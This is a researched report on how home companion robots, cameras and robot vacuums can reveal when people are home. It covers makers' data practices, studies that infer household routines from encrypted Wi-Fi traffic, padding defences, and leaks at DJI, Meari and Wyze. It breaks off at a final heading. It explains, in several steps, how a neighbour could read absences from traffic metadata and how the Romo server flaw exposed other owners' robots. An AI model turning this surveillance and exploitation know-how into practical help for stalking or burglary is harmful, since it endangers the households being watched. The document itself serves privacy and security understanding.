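# Home companion robots and the data they hold on when people are home

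## What does a companion robot record about who is home and when?

A companion robot is a physical device for the home that talks with people and is sold partly to provide company. Companion robots range from talking toys for children to humanoids about the height of an adult. Newer models produce speech using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A robot's memory is whatever its software keeps between conversations. It can include transcripts of conversations, facts extracted from them, profiles of the people in the house and maps of its rooms.

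Part of this memory is occupancy data, meaning any record that can reveal whether anyone is home at a given time, and who. Many older household devices, such as doorbell cameras, also produce occupancy data, but many companion robots have to detect people to work as advertised. An Amazon Alexa speaker waits for a command. By contrast, *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older adults, can light up and speak when its user walks into the room. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026), a preprint about older adults and robots of this type, also describes sensors that detect a user's presence so that the robot can start a conversation.

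### Products on sale and products still to come

Talking toys are among the smallest companion robots. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 holiday report, including the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed animal, and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the group's main warnings were about what those two toys told researchers, including where to look for knives in a house. Energize Lab sells two small robots for adults as well as children. Eilik is a desk robot that costs about $140, and the 70-gram Eiliko chats over Wi-Fi. Energize Lab's product page *Eilik AI Station* advertises that Eilik, with an added AI unit, "notices your return" and asks for attention when its user has been quiet for a while.

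ElliQ looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. Its maker, the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, has sold it since 2022 and charges a $250 initiation fee and at least $40 a month. An 88-year-old widower in New York State whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed has lived alone with it for about four years.

The EBO Max is a $599.99 camera on wheels, small enough to hold in one hand. It patrols the home on a schedule, follows people and pets, and carries video calls. Researchers at Monash University list its maker, Enabot, among the brands marketed to families with young children, so the people it films will often be too young to consent.

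NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, is one of the larger companion robots at 5 feet 6 inches and 66 pounds. 1X opened orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. Contrary Research's *1X*, a profile for investors, describes the company as making its initial consumer deployments.

Two other machines are due in the near future. In May 2026 Colin Angle, the former iRobot chief executive, showed a prototype of a furry robot called the Familiar, which the company he now leads expects to sell in 2027 (Banino, 2026, *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet*). The Chinese manufacturer UBTech has announced the Uworld U1, a line of humanoids designed to learn routines and recognise emotions, according to Mehrotra (2026) in *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots*. For now, statements about what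 either machine remembers describe only its design.

### What the makers say they keep

Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025) gives the fullest account. Users provide their full name, full address, date of birth, family members and details of their living situation when they register. The robot's cameras and microphones monitor the surroundings to detect whether the user is nearby. The company may also collect the contents of conversations as text, audio or video, along with sleeping habits, location data, the length of each interaction, the user's response time, and "when, how and where" the user accessed the device. It keeps personal information for at least six years after a person stops using the robot, but promises to delete the data of anyone who withdraws consent, with legal exceptions.

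A log showing that a home is silent in the afternoons is of little use to a burglar who doesn't know the address. An executive at Intuition Robotics told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the company encrypts user information and separates identifying details. That separation would protect a household even after a leak, if the intruder could not rejoin the two sets of data.

Enabot is less precise. On its product page, *EBO Max FamilyBot*, it advertises that the robot recognises family members by face, voice and appearance and "learns their routines and preferences". It gives the limit there as ten face profiles and one voice, but on a page of the same name in its online shop, it gives the limit as twenty faces in one place and ten in another. Enabot also states on the shop page that recordings and other data stay on the robot's memory card, yet it offers subscribers cloud storage on the product page.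 Presumably the assurance covers only owners who do not subscribe.

In their launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise a memory that carries context across conversations, with appointments, birthday reminders and grocery lists. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated a day earlier, covers contact details, payments and activity on the company's website, but not the robot's video, audio or maps. 1X may since have issued a separate notice for those. The trade publication The Robot Report noted that the company has also promised zones that the robot will never enter and the ability to blur the faces of people it deals with. Blurring protects identity better than occupancy data, since a figure with a blurred face in the kitchen at half past three still shows that someone is home.

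Angle told The Robot Report that the Familiar, by contrast, runs its behaviour software entirely on the device and avoids constant streaming to the cloud. That would leave less data for a company employee or a server intruder to find, but it would not protect data on the robot from someone who has the robot itself.

A maker can advertise that a robot will learn routines without disclosing whether the software stores "out from nine to five" as a sentence, as a table of timestamps, or in some form that nobody could easily read. The table below therefore lists what a person could learn from each kind of record if they could read it.

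| Record | Example | What it shows about presence |
|---|---|---|
| Audio and transcripts | Intuition Robotics may keep text, audio and video of conversations with ElliQ | Someone was in the room at that minute; the words may also mention plans |
| Video | The EBO Max sends live video to a phone | Who is in view, and which rooms are empty |
| Floor maps | The EBO Max maps the home to find its way | Nothing about time alone; with other records, which room a person is in |
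| Recognised faces | Enabot offers a profile for each family member | Which resident is in, and whether a visitor is there |
| Activity logs | ElliQ's timestamps; the EBO Max's log of events at home | The shape of the day, including long gaps |
| Schedules and reminders | NEO's chore list and appointments | Hours when the owner expects to be out, and dates ahead |
| Extracted facts | Sleeping habits, preferences | A habit already in words, with no analysis left to do |

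### Home now, usually out, away next week

These records answer different questions, and it is worth keeping the questions apart because the answers go stale at very different speeds.

Finding out whether someone is home now requires live or nearly live access. A fixed camera covers one room, so an empty picture doesn't show that the whole home is empty. A robot that moves can check the other rooms. According to TWICE's *Preorders Open For Enabot's EBO Max*, the EBO Max can find family members and look into different areas of the home, and Enabot confirms to customers that they can drive it from another country. According to *NEO*, 1X's specification page for its humanoid, owners can do the same from "anywhere in the world" through a phone app and a virtual-reality headset. Anyone who obtained the owner's login could presumably look around too, though what they saw would be out of date within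 minutes.

Old records can reveal a household's routine, the repeated pattern of presence and activity from which someone can predict when the home will be empty or occupied. But a robot may record nobody either because the house is empty or because the person at home is asleep upstairs. Suppose, as an invented example, that a house is empty for half of all weekday afternoon hours, and a tabletop robot detects a person in 60 per cent of the hours they are home. Out of 100 afternoon hours, it records nobody in the 50 when the house is empty and in another 20 when somebody is home. The house is therefore empty in 50 of the 70 hours with no detection, or 71 per cent. For a patrolling robot that detects people in 95 per cent of the hours they are home, the figure is 50 in 52.5, or about 95 per cent.

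A long history can make up for a poor sensor. If someone were always home at two o'clock on Tuesdays, the probability that the tabletop robot would miss them eight weeks in a row is 0.4 to the eighth power, or less than one in a thousand. This assumes that each miss is independent of the last, which would not be true of a person who naps at two every day. Once someone has worked out a routine, it stays useful until a job, a school term or a person's health changes.

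Some settings directly record a household's routine. According to 1X's launch statement, owners set a time for chores and "come back to a cleaner space every day", so the chore schedule is a fair guide to when they leave. Enabot lets users schedule hours for the camera to be off, so a family that wants privacy in the evening and surveillance during the working day will enter a schedule that shows when it is usually home.

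A robot's records can reveal an announced absence, such as a holiday, without any pattern of past activity. If a child tells a toy panda that the family leaves for the beach on Saturday, one line of the transcript gives both the fact and the date. Until the family returns, that line is far better information than any inference from timestamps. Some robots also ask questions that may prompt such remarks. The Robot Report describes a feature in which ElliQ uses ordinary conversation, such as asking about a trip, to score how well older users manage everyday tasks. The same software monitors changes in sleep, mood and daily activity and can alert relatives and clinicians.

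A home robot can pick up people's plans even when they aren't speaking to it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It's like a pet. . . but my pet doesn't collect data about me*, presented families with a scenario in which a woman dictates tomorrow's to-do list at her desk at night while the household robot rolls down the hallway to collect the bins, its long-range microphones still on for commands. The researchers brought 36 people from 15 households into a laboratory furnished as a living room and asked them to design a robot they could accept. Participants did not trust robots or manufacturers to respect household members' data. The sample was small and well educated, and a researcher steered the robot by hand, so the study is evidence of what people fear from such robots but provides little information about how much real ones overhear.

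### Who can reach the records

The account holder, whose login controls the device, can usually see the most data and can often give others access. ElliQ's users can approve relatives who call in through the robot, and can link services that let a carer see their medication routine. Enabot tells customers to confirm the identity of anyone they invite into the app before giving them access.

Other residents and guests can often access a robot just by being in the room with it. The robot also records them, even if they have never opened the app. Li and colleagues point out that this problem is worse with a robot than with a fixed speaker, because a robot can move into or past private areas where people do not expect a microphone.

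Company staff and contractors may also have access to the data. Intuition Robotics says hosting and data-analytics firms are among those that may receive personal information. It also reserves the right to disclose data in response to a subpoena or search warrant and to transfer it to a buyer of the company. 1X employees can remotely supervise the NEO robot for chores it has not yet learned, at times the owner has scheduled.

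Outside attackers get in through a flaw in the maker's servers, a weakness in the robot or a stolen password, but a person in the street or the flat next door may need none of these. The robot's wireless signals reveal at least part of its traffic metadata, which is the timing, size and destination of its network messages. Encryption hides the content of those messages but not the fact that the robot sent them.

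Makers mostly write as if the danger came from outside the household. Enabot assures customers that their data stays private as long as "your phone and memory card remain secure". This is reasonable advice for someone who lives alone and set up the robot personally, but it fails when the person with the phone is the threat. A man who installs a roaming camera and later moves out may keep the login, and a daughter who buys one for her father can look into his rooms whenever she likes, whether or not he knows. Encrypting the stream between robot and phone doesn't help, because the person receiving it is the one the resident may have reason to fear. This kind of access requires no security flaw, and the software has no evident way to distinguish a worried relative from a controlling one.

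### Exposure and misuse

Exposure here means that unauthorised people could reach data, whether or not anyone used it. Misuse means that someone used access to a device or its data to watch, harass, rob or control a person.

TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* relays an investigation by The Verge, which found that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations, about 190 per robot, from what appeared to be every active robot the company had. This access does not prove that anyone robbed or stalked even one household. Azdoufal may be the only outsider who found the opening, and many of the conversations may contain nothing about anyone's whereabouts.

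A low count of known misuse does not show that exposure did no harm. A burglar has no reason to explain how he picked a house, and a victim who never learns of a leak cannot connect it with the break-in. Misuse can also happen without exposure, because exposure by definition involves unauthorised people. A partner who watches through an account he set up himself is an authorised user, so surveys of data leaks will not count him.

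## Can a household's routine be read from encrypted device traffic?

Apthorpe, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Keeping the Smart Home Private with Smart(er) IoT Traffic Shaping* that where an outsider listens determines how much of a home's traffic metadata they can see. A neighbour without the Wi-Fi password can see when each device sends a message, how large the message is, and the device's hardware address, which often identifies the manufacturer. An internet provider can't see the hardware addresses, because the home's router puts all the devices behind a single internet address, but it can see which servers the devices contact.

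Encryption leaves these details exposed partly because the network needs addresses to deliver data. Devices also transmit by radio, so a nearby receiver can detect each transmission and how long it lasts.

Researchers generally infer a household's routine from encrypted traffic in four steps. First, they identify the devices from their hardware addresses, the names some broadcast over Bluetooth, or the timing of their traffic. Next, they distinguish active devices from idle ones by traffic volume, since a television receives far more data during a film than on standby. Then they estimate each device's location from its signal strength at several receivers. Finally, they compare activity across days. If a phone and a laptop both stop transmitting at nine each weekday and resume at half past four, their owner probably spends the day elsewhere. An error in one step can cause errors in later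 ones, so someone who mistakes a laptop for a smart plug will also misinterpret its traffic at midnight.

### From single devices to whole homes

The early experiments took place in laboratories. In *A Smart Home is No Castle* (2017), Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster found that the traffic rates of all four devices they tested revealed what users were doing. Apthorpe and colleagues then extended the test to fourteen devices and found the same for all of them. Traffic from a bedside sleep monitor peaked when the user turned off the light and went to bed at 12:30 a.m., got up briefly at 6:30, and got up for good at 9:15. A security camera sent a burst of data each time it detected movement, which the researchers simulated with a black square moving on a white screen.

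The researchers attribute their success to how few things such devices do. A smart socket only turns on or off, so a burst of traffic from it almost certainly means it was switched, whereas a burst from a laptop could come from almost any activity. Companion robots probably fall in between. A burst from one might be a conversation, a video call, a scheduled patrol or a software update, and only some of these require someone to be home. But a robot that contacted its maker's servers whenever someone entered the room would produce much the same telltale burst as the camera.

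Acar, Fereidooni and colleagues (2018), in *Peek-a-Boo*, automated the whole process with machine learning and tested it on 22 devices. Their software identified devices that use ZigBee, a low-power radio standard for sensors and switches, with 93 per cent accuracy. It detected whether a device was active with an average F1 score of 91 per cent, and which state the device was in, such as on or off, with a score of 94 per cent. An F1 score combines the share of real events that the software detects with the share of its detections that are correct. It is a harder test than accuracy here because most devices are idle most of the time, so software that always labelled every device idle would usually be correct. On one motion sensor, the kind of device that bears most directly on whether anyone is home, the better of two methods was 96 per cent accurate but had an F1 score of only 74 per cent.

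For the last step, 15 people went through daily activities in a mock smart home, one at a time. The software recognised simple actions, such as controlling a device, every time. It was 93 to 95 per cent accurate for activities that unfold over time, such as walking between rooms or entering and leaving the home, though the researchers had only two test recordings of each activity.

Acar and colleagues point out that an outsider has to get all four of their stages right, so the probabilities multiply. Their figures give 0.93 × 0.91 × 0.94 × 0.95, or about a 76% chance of success. This is a rough estimate, because two of the figures are F1 scores and the errors may not be independent. The software was also trained on devices of the same brand and type as those it had to recognise. A neighbour would first have to find out which devices the household has and buy the same ones. The researchers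 expected more errors in homes where several people do things at once.

### Three weeks in one flat

A bachelor's thesis and a shorter paper from Leipzig University describe the same experiment, which tested whether someone with ordinary IT skills could read a real household's routine from its encrypted device traffic. The thesis is Burgiel's *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025), and the paper, by Roszeitis, Burgiel and colleagues (2026), has the same main title.

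The home was a five-room flat with ten wireless devices: a phone, a laptop, a television, a games console, a router, two smart bulbs, a smart plug, a motion sensor, and a temperature and humidity sensor. Two guests' phones were also present for one night. The researchers put three small, cheap computers with plug-in antennas in the living room, which stood in for the flat next door, and recorded the traffic for three weeks with the residents' consent. They used no machine learning and did not try to decrypt the traffic.

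They could identify most of the devices at least by manufacturer and see when someone was using the phone, the laptop or the television. From one day's traffic, Burgiel inferred that a resident got up at about six, worked on a laptop in what seemed to be an office, watched television over lunch, played a console game in the early evening and went to bed around midnight. The guests were easy to spot because one new phone appeared at about nine in the evening and another about an hour later. Phone use died down towards two in the morning, and both new phones disappeared shortly before noon.

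Other parts of the attempt failed. Traffic from the bulbs, the plug and the sensors didn't show whether somebody was using them. Signal strength pointed in the wrong direction for two of the six fixed devices the researchers tried to locate. Both accounts list the humidity sensor, but the paper lists a bulb as the other device and the thesis lists the motion sensor. Burgiel also had trouble telling the kitchen from the bathroom.

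Even the successful inferences are open to doubt. Roszeitis and colleagues interpret a spike in one guest's traffic at four in the morning as the guest waking up, whereas Burgiel attributes the guests' overnight traffic to background processes on their phones. On the reconstructed day, the resident's phone stayed in the living room overnight, and Burgiel could not tell whether the resident had fallen asleep there or left the phone behind.

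The evidence on absence, which matters most for burglary, is thinner than the rest. It comes from a preliminary run, also three weeks long, with one receiver, fewer devices and gaps in the data. On most weekdays, the phone and laptop went quiet from around nine until half past four, and Burgiel inferred that the resident was at university. That is plausible, but Burgiel calls the reconstructed schedule a set of educated guesses, and neither study gives an error rate for absences. In the main experiment, the phone and laptop also went quiet one afternoon, from about a quarter past three until about half past four, while the television was streaming. Someone who followed only the phone and laptop, as in the preliminary run, could have concluded that the flat was empty when the resident was apparently at home.

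Other homes would not necessarily give the same results. The receivers were in the same flat as the devices, behind one interior wall. The researchers had fixed the router to the least busy radio channel nearby, so the receivers did not have to follow it from one channel to another. They also recorded the devices during installation, when two of them briefly opened unencrypted networks and a phone app sent the home's Wi-Fi password in plain text. A neighbour would have to be listening during those few minutes to capture the same data. More than 15 networks were in range of the flat, and a neighbour would first have to work out which belonged to whom. The experiment also tracked only one resident's phone, and in a family of four, an observer could infer very little from one silent phone about whether the house was empty.

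Even without these advantages, one success is weak evidence of how often the method would work. If it worked in only one home in twenty, researchers who picked a home at random would still have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at the first attempt. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a single success therefore rules out only success rates below one in twenty. The studies do show that the attack is possible with cheap equipment and modest skill.

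The researchers also found that the phone was the most revealing device, so a household has much of this exposure whether or not it owns a companion robot.

### A robot vacuum and the electricity meter

No published study appears to have run such a test on a companion robot. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots that run on large AI models. The traffic-analysis studies they cite concern robot vacuums and industrial or collaborative robots.

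*Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee, 2024) reports the closest test of a home robot. The researchers ran a Roomba i7 vacuum in a home in Oslo, triggered six kinds of event ten times each, and looked for message sizes that always occurred together. They then tested whether the same combinations would identify the same events in a Drammen home with a different size and layout. The table gives the best result for each event.

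| Event | What it would suggest | Recognised, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cleaning starts | The owner is often out at this hour | 10 | 0 |
| Owner opens the phone app | The owner is using the phone, at home or elsewhere | 10 | 0 |
| Someone removes the dust bin | Somebody is home | 7 | 0 |
| Cleaning starts automatically, for example when the owner's phone leaves | The owner has just gone out | 6 | 10 |
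| Owner starts cleaning from the app | The owner is using the phone | 0 | 0 |
| Someone presses the "Clean" button | Somebody is home | 0 | 0 |

Five of the nine combinations from Oslo failed completely in Drammen. Automatic cleaning was the most direct sign of a departure but also among the least reliable, as only 6 of its 16 apparent detections were correct. Scheduled cleaning is a less direct sign, because people can stay home while the robot works, but the method recognised it perfectly. NEO's chore schedule and the EBO Max's scheduled patrols might be just as recognisable. However, message sizes depend on a robot's software, so an update could make an old combination useless.

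Electricity use can show whether someone is home, even in a home with no smart devices. *How good is good enough?* (2015) describes how researchers infer occupancy from the household meter, which usually records more consumption when someone is in. Unlike motion sensors, the meter requires no equipment in the rooms.

French smart meters record a home's total electricity consumption every half hour. *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (2023), from the Paris firm Hello Watt, presents a method that uses such readings to find when a home is vacant. It looks for abrupt changes in consumption and for spikes that recur at regular intervals, presumably because some appliances switch on whether or not anyone is there. Hello Watt describes the results on real and simulated homes as encouraging. According to *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using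 Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data* (2023), fine-grained readings can match the accuracy of dedicated sensors, but coarse readings make the task considerably harder.

Meter readings go to the energy company, so a neighbour can't pick them up as easily as Wi-Fi metadata. Encrypting the readings in transit stops outsiders from reading them, but the company still can. *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes one remedy, in which software adds up encrypted readings before the company receives them.

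### Hiding activity in extra traffic

The standard defence against traffic analysis is traffic shaping, which changes the timing and volume of messages so that they no longer reflect what people do. In the simplest form, a device sends messages of the same size at the same interval all day, so an observer sees the same traffic whether the household is talking, asleep or away. When the device has nothing to send, it fills the messages with dummy data, known as padding. When it has more data than the messages can hold, some of it has to wait.

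Apthorpe and colleagues found that constant padding took about 40 kilobytes a second, or about 104 gigabytes a month, if their devices were to keep working without long delays. In *Spying on the Smart Home* (2017), Apthorpe, Reisman and colleagues considered that figure well within the data limits of many homes, but in the 2018 paper Apthorpe and colleagues called it excessive for all but the most generous internet plans.

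They therefore proposed stochastic traffic padding, which sends dummy data only some of the time. Whenever somebody uses a device, the software shapes its traffic into a burst of fixed length and volume. At random other times, it sends an identical-looking burst of dummy data. If somebody uses the device in a fraction p of periods, and the software adds a fake burst in a fraction q of the rest, the share of bursts that are real is p / (p + (1 − p)q). If p and q are both 1 per cent, about half the bursts are real. Raising q to 9 per cent reduces the share to about a tenth.

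The researchers replayed twelve hours of ordinary traffic from a smart speaker, a sleep monitor and a smart switch through this software. Reducing the real share to a tenth added about 27 bytes a second across all three devices, or roughly 71 megabytes a month, which is less than a thousandth of the extra data that constant padding adds.

However, the formula measures how well the software hides a single event, while a burglar may care only about whether anyone is home. With one-minute periods and p and q both fixed at 1 per cent, the device sends about 29 bursts on an ordinary day, half of them fake. When the family is away, it sends only the 14 or so fake ones, and anyone who counted bursts for a few days could notice the drop. The design allows the software to consider earlier activity when deciding whether to add a burst, so in principle it could send more fakes once the real ones stop.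 Constant padding avoids the problem because the traffic is the same whether or not anyone is home.

Disguising a robot that streams video would also take more data than disguising a smart switch, since every fake session has to resemble a real one. In a hypothetical case, one fake hour of video a day at 1 megabit a second would add 13.5 gigabytes a month.

Acar and colleagues tried a related idea, generating false activity so that a home would seem occupied while its owners were out. When false data made up the equivalent of 10 per cent of the packets, the software's score for detecting active devices fell by 13 per cent, and at 90 per cent it fell by about 57 per cent. But they inserted the false data into the software's training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how well false traffic would work against a neighbour who trained the same software on clean recordings from devices bought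 in a shop.

Where the shaping takes place also matters. Software on the home router can hide activity from an internet provider, but a neighbour's receiver picks up the robot's own radio signal before the router can alter the traffic. A virtual private network (VPN), which bundles a home's traffic into one encrypted stream, has the same gap if it begins at the router. It may not stop a determined internet provider either. *A Comprehensive Survey on Smart Home IoT Fingerprinting* (2025) lists later attacks that expose habits through a VPN, including one that can classify traffic despite both a VPN and padding. To protect a household from a neighbour, the maker would have to build shaping into the robot. Apthorpe and colleagues doubted that manufacturers would accept the extra load on their servers unless customers became much more concerned about metadata.

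### What a neighbour gains over watching the house

Padding can't help against a neighbour who sees the resident leave for work, as Apthorpe and colleagues acknowledge, and many neighbours can see this. A burglar can spot a missing car or a week's post on the mat without equipment or software, or ring the doorbell and find out in a minute. A burglar who chooses houses by what is visible from the street would gain little from three weeks of traffic recordings that might confuse an afternoon in front of the television with an absence.

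Recording traffic is more useful where watching the home is difficult. The equipment can run unattended all night, behind a wall, in a block where nobody can see the neighbours' front doors. It can also detect activity that curtains would hide. Burgiel could tell that two visitors had stayed overnight, roughly when they stopped using their phones, and that one of them had probably slept in the living room. Such details are of little use to a thief but could matter a great deal to somebody fixated on one person.

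Such an observer may also already know who lives in the household, which phone is whose and where the resident works. That would remove much of the guesswork that made Burgiel's reconstruction uncertain. After seeing the resident leave a few times, the observer could match those departures to quiet periods in the recorded traffic, then use the traffic alone to tell when the resident is out.

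## Which cameras, speakers and robot vacuums have leaked household data?

Leaks from the companies behind home devices have exposed pictures, maps and activity logs, sometimes from thousands of homes at once, whereas someone who records encrypted traffic has to infer what a household is doing. Like companion robots, home cameras and robot vacuums can capture images and often sound, and their owners control them through an app and the maker's servers. They don't keep a memory of conversations, as the Eiliko robot does.

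Household data has leaked because some servers didn't check who was requesting it and some companies left stored images open to anyone with the link. Software has also sent recordings to the wrong customers, and contractors have posted images they were supposed to label.

### One token for nearly 7,000 vacuums

The Chinese drone company DJI makes the Romo, a robot vacuum that has a camera and a microphone and costs about $2,000. Sammy Azdoufal, who also discovered the Eiliko exposure, bought one and wanted to steer it with a PlayStation 5 controller. He leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company and is not a security professional, according to Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, a copy of The Verge's report from February 2026.

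The Romo and its app communicate through DJI's servers using a messaging system called MQTT. Each device publishes its messages under a heading called a topic, and an app subscribes to the topics it needs. The app connects using a token, a digital key that identifies the owner, and the server should then let it subscribe only to topics from that owner's robot. Azdoufal used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to figure out how this exchange worked, then extracted his own Romo's token and used it to connect a program he had built. DJI's servers accepted the token but did not check which robots it covered, so they also sent him messages from other people's robots. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, warns that AI coding tools make it easier for people with little technical knowledge to find and exploit such flaws.

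On 10 February 2026, Azdoufal demonstrated his access to a reporter from The Verge. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages, or about 15 per device. The robots reported every three seconds which rooms they were cleaning, what obstacles they had met and when they were returning to the charger, so 15 messages covered about 45 seconds of activity. This showed what the robots were doing at the time, but learning a household's routine would have required a much longer connection.

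A second test was more worrying because it showed how someone could spy on a particular household. Using only the 14-digit serial number of a Romo in the home of one of the reporter's colleagues, Azdoufal could see that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent of its battery left, and he obtained an accurate floor plan of the home. For the thousands of other robots, he could get only a rough location from their internet addresses. A burglar with that list would know that a vacuum was running somewhere in a city, but not in which home. Someone who had copied the serial number while visiting a home would already know the address.

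Reports differ on how much Azdoufal could see and hear. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* (2026) describes access to live camera feeds and microphone audio from nearly 7,000 vacuums. The Verge's reporter saw him open only the video from his own Romo, which he did without entering its security PIN before walking into the room and waving. By then, DJI had blocked him from steering the colleague's robot or using its camera and microphone. He said he had also tested the camera and microphone with a friend. None of these reports describes him watching strangers. The evidence that he could have is his own account and DJI's admission that the flaw created a "theoretical potential for unauthorized access to live video".

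### How DJI responded

DJI told The Verge that it had found the flaw itself in late January and fixed it with automatic updates on 8 and 10 February. The first update had not reached all its servers. About half an hour before the demonstration, the company had sent The Verge a statement that the issue was "resolved last week". By the next morning, Azdoufal had lost access to every robot, including his own. He doubts that DJI found the flaw first, and he said other vulnerabilities remained, including the one that let him bypass the PIN on his own video.

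DJI also said that nearly all the activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". In a later post, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, it said it had found no evidence that anyone misused customer data, and did not mention the exceptions. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that Azdoufal shared an email promising him $30,000 for one of his findings. DJI confirmed it had paid a researcher, but did not name the person or the finding.

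DJI stressed that the Romo had always encrypted its messages to the server and that data from European robots was stored in the United States, but neither measure would have kept Azdoufal out. Encryption protected the messages only on their way to the server, which then sent them in readable form to any subscriber it accepted. Azdoufal was in Barcelona and could see devices in several regions. Kevin Finisterre, a security researcher, told The Verge that storing data in the United States would not stop DJI employees in China from accessing it either.

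Security certifications did not guarantee that a product was free of flaws. DJI's privacy page, *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, lists three from 2025, before the company found the flaw. One is for ETSI EN 303 645, a European security standard for connected consumer devices. DJI has since had the newer Romo P2 and its app tested for weaknesses, and the testers found only low-risk ones. However, the company's summary mentions only the device and the app, and the February flaw was on the servers.

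The second-generation Romo, announced in September 2026, has a Local Data Mode that cuts the robot's internet connection entirely, according to TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum*. While this mode is on, a server flaw like the one Azdoufal found could not expose new video or maps, though the owner would presumably lose remote access.

The US government has concentrated on where robots come from, though an American company can omit a permission check just as easily as a Chinese one. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of restricted equipment, according to the Taiwanese news report *大疆機器人吸塵器爆嚴重漏洞 數千家庭恐遭遠端監控* (商傳媒, 2026). The restriction affects future models that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and can move and operate remotely, so it would not cover a robot as small as the 70-gram Eiliko.

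### Baby monitors from 300 brands

A month after the Romo demonstration, Azdoufal reported a very similar fault at Meari Technology, which supplies the hardware, apps and servers behind more than 300 brands of home camera and baby monitor. *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL* (Beardsley, 2026) explains that Meari's server restricted who could publish messages but not who could receive them. Anyone with an ordinary account could therefore subscribe to alerts from cameras in other people's homes.

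*Over 1 Million Baby Monitors, Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Azdoufal received thousands of messages from more than 2,000 cameras within minutes, using just one of Meari's regional servers. The one million figure is an estimate of how many devices the flaws may have exposed, not a count of homes that anyone saw inside.

These messages revealed more about when people were home than the Romo's did, because a vacuum can run in an empty home. A motion alert gives the minute when something moved, and Meari's alerts also linked to pictures that could show whether it was a person or a pet. Someone who collected a camera's alerts for several weeks could work out much of the household's routine, at least in the room with the camera.

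Another flaw, in a different part of Meari's system, revealed a camera's internet address to anyone who had its serial number. An attacker could get these numbers from the stream of alerts. Beardsley (2026), a security researcher, warns in *Meari OpenAPI device status IDOR* that combining the two flaws could help an attacker stalk people and select "high-value or vulnerable households", though neither advisory describes a victim.

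Problems at a supplier can also affect customers who have never heard of it. In November 2026, the researcher Jose Lomeli published six flaws in the app and servers for devices from Dreame, another robot vacuum maker. Schock (2026) reports in *Dreamehome* that the worst flaw let anyone with a Dreame account obtain the login details for another customer's account through Meari's camera platform. An intruder could then watch live video and use the camera's microphone and speaker. Lomeli said that the server flaws had been closed but that Android users also needed to update the app. Schock does not say how many homes were affected and found no security notice from Dreame.

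### Pictures that anyone could open

Meari separately exposed pictures through links to files on a rented storage service. Anyone with a link could open the file without logging in, and the links never expired. Underhill reports that Azdoufal accessed thousands of images, including some of children.

Meari had scrambled some baby-monitor images, but weakly, because the method used the device's serial number, which appeared in the same message as the link. Meari's apps and devices also shared built-in cryptographic keys, which the company could not easily replace without reinstalling the software on cameras it had already sold.

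Some cameras are exposed to the internet even when the company's servers have no flaw. 404 Media's *40,000 Cameras, From Bird Feeders to Baby Monitors, Exposed to the Internet* reports that the security company Bitsight found more than 40,000 unsecured cameras and downloaded content from thousands of systems. The total includes cameras in hospitals, on public transport and on cash machines, so it is not an estimate of affected homes. If a home camera is exposed, its live picture may show whether anyone is in the room, though not necessarily the address.

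Such weaknesses are common but not universal. In November 2026, *가정용 홈캠, 사생활 유출 취약점 확인* (홍, 2026) reported security flaws in ten home cameras on sale in South Korea, some of which let outsiders view video of the inside of the home. The Verge's report on the Romo also mentions tests of robot vacuums by South Korean government agencies in 2025. The agencies found that an intruder could watch live video from a Dreame model and steal photographs from an Ecovacs and a Narwal. Samsung and LG vacuums scored well in the same tests, and a Roborock model did fine.

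### Thirteen thousand people shown the wrong camera

Wyze, which makes home security cameras, exposed recordings without being attacked. On 16 February 2024, a failure at Amazon's cloud service disconnected Wyze's cameras for several hours. Wyze said in its *Update on Investigation of 2/16/24 Security Issue* (2024) that about 13,000 users received small preview images from other people's cameras as the cameras came back online, and that 1,504 users tapped on them. Most taps only enlarged the picture, but CBS News (2024) reports that in some cases strangers could view a recorded video.

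Wyze traced the error to caching software it had recently added from another company. Such software keeps temporary copies of data so that an app can load them quickly. Wyze said that so many cameras reconnected at once that the software mixed up device and user identifiers and attached recordings to the wrong accounts (9to5Mac, 2024). The company blocked access to the recordings, notified affected users and added another verification step.

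These figures don't establish how many homes appeared in the images. Wyze counted the people who received images, but several people could have received images from the same home, or one person could have received images from several homes. The Record describes the 1,504 as users whose images other people opened, while Wyze described them in its statement as the people who tapped on the images. The Record also reports Wyze's assurance that the incident did not affect 99.75 per cent of its customers. If the 13,000 were the remaining 0.25 per cent, Wyze had about 5.2 million customers.

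A mix-up like this is of little use to a burglar, who cannot choose the home and probably would not know where it is. It still invades the privacy of the people on camera. A strong password or an encrypted connection would not have protected them, because Wyze's own system sent their pictures to someone else's account.

### What the Roomba testers had agreed to

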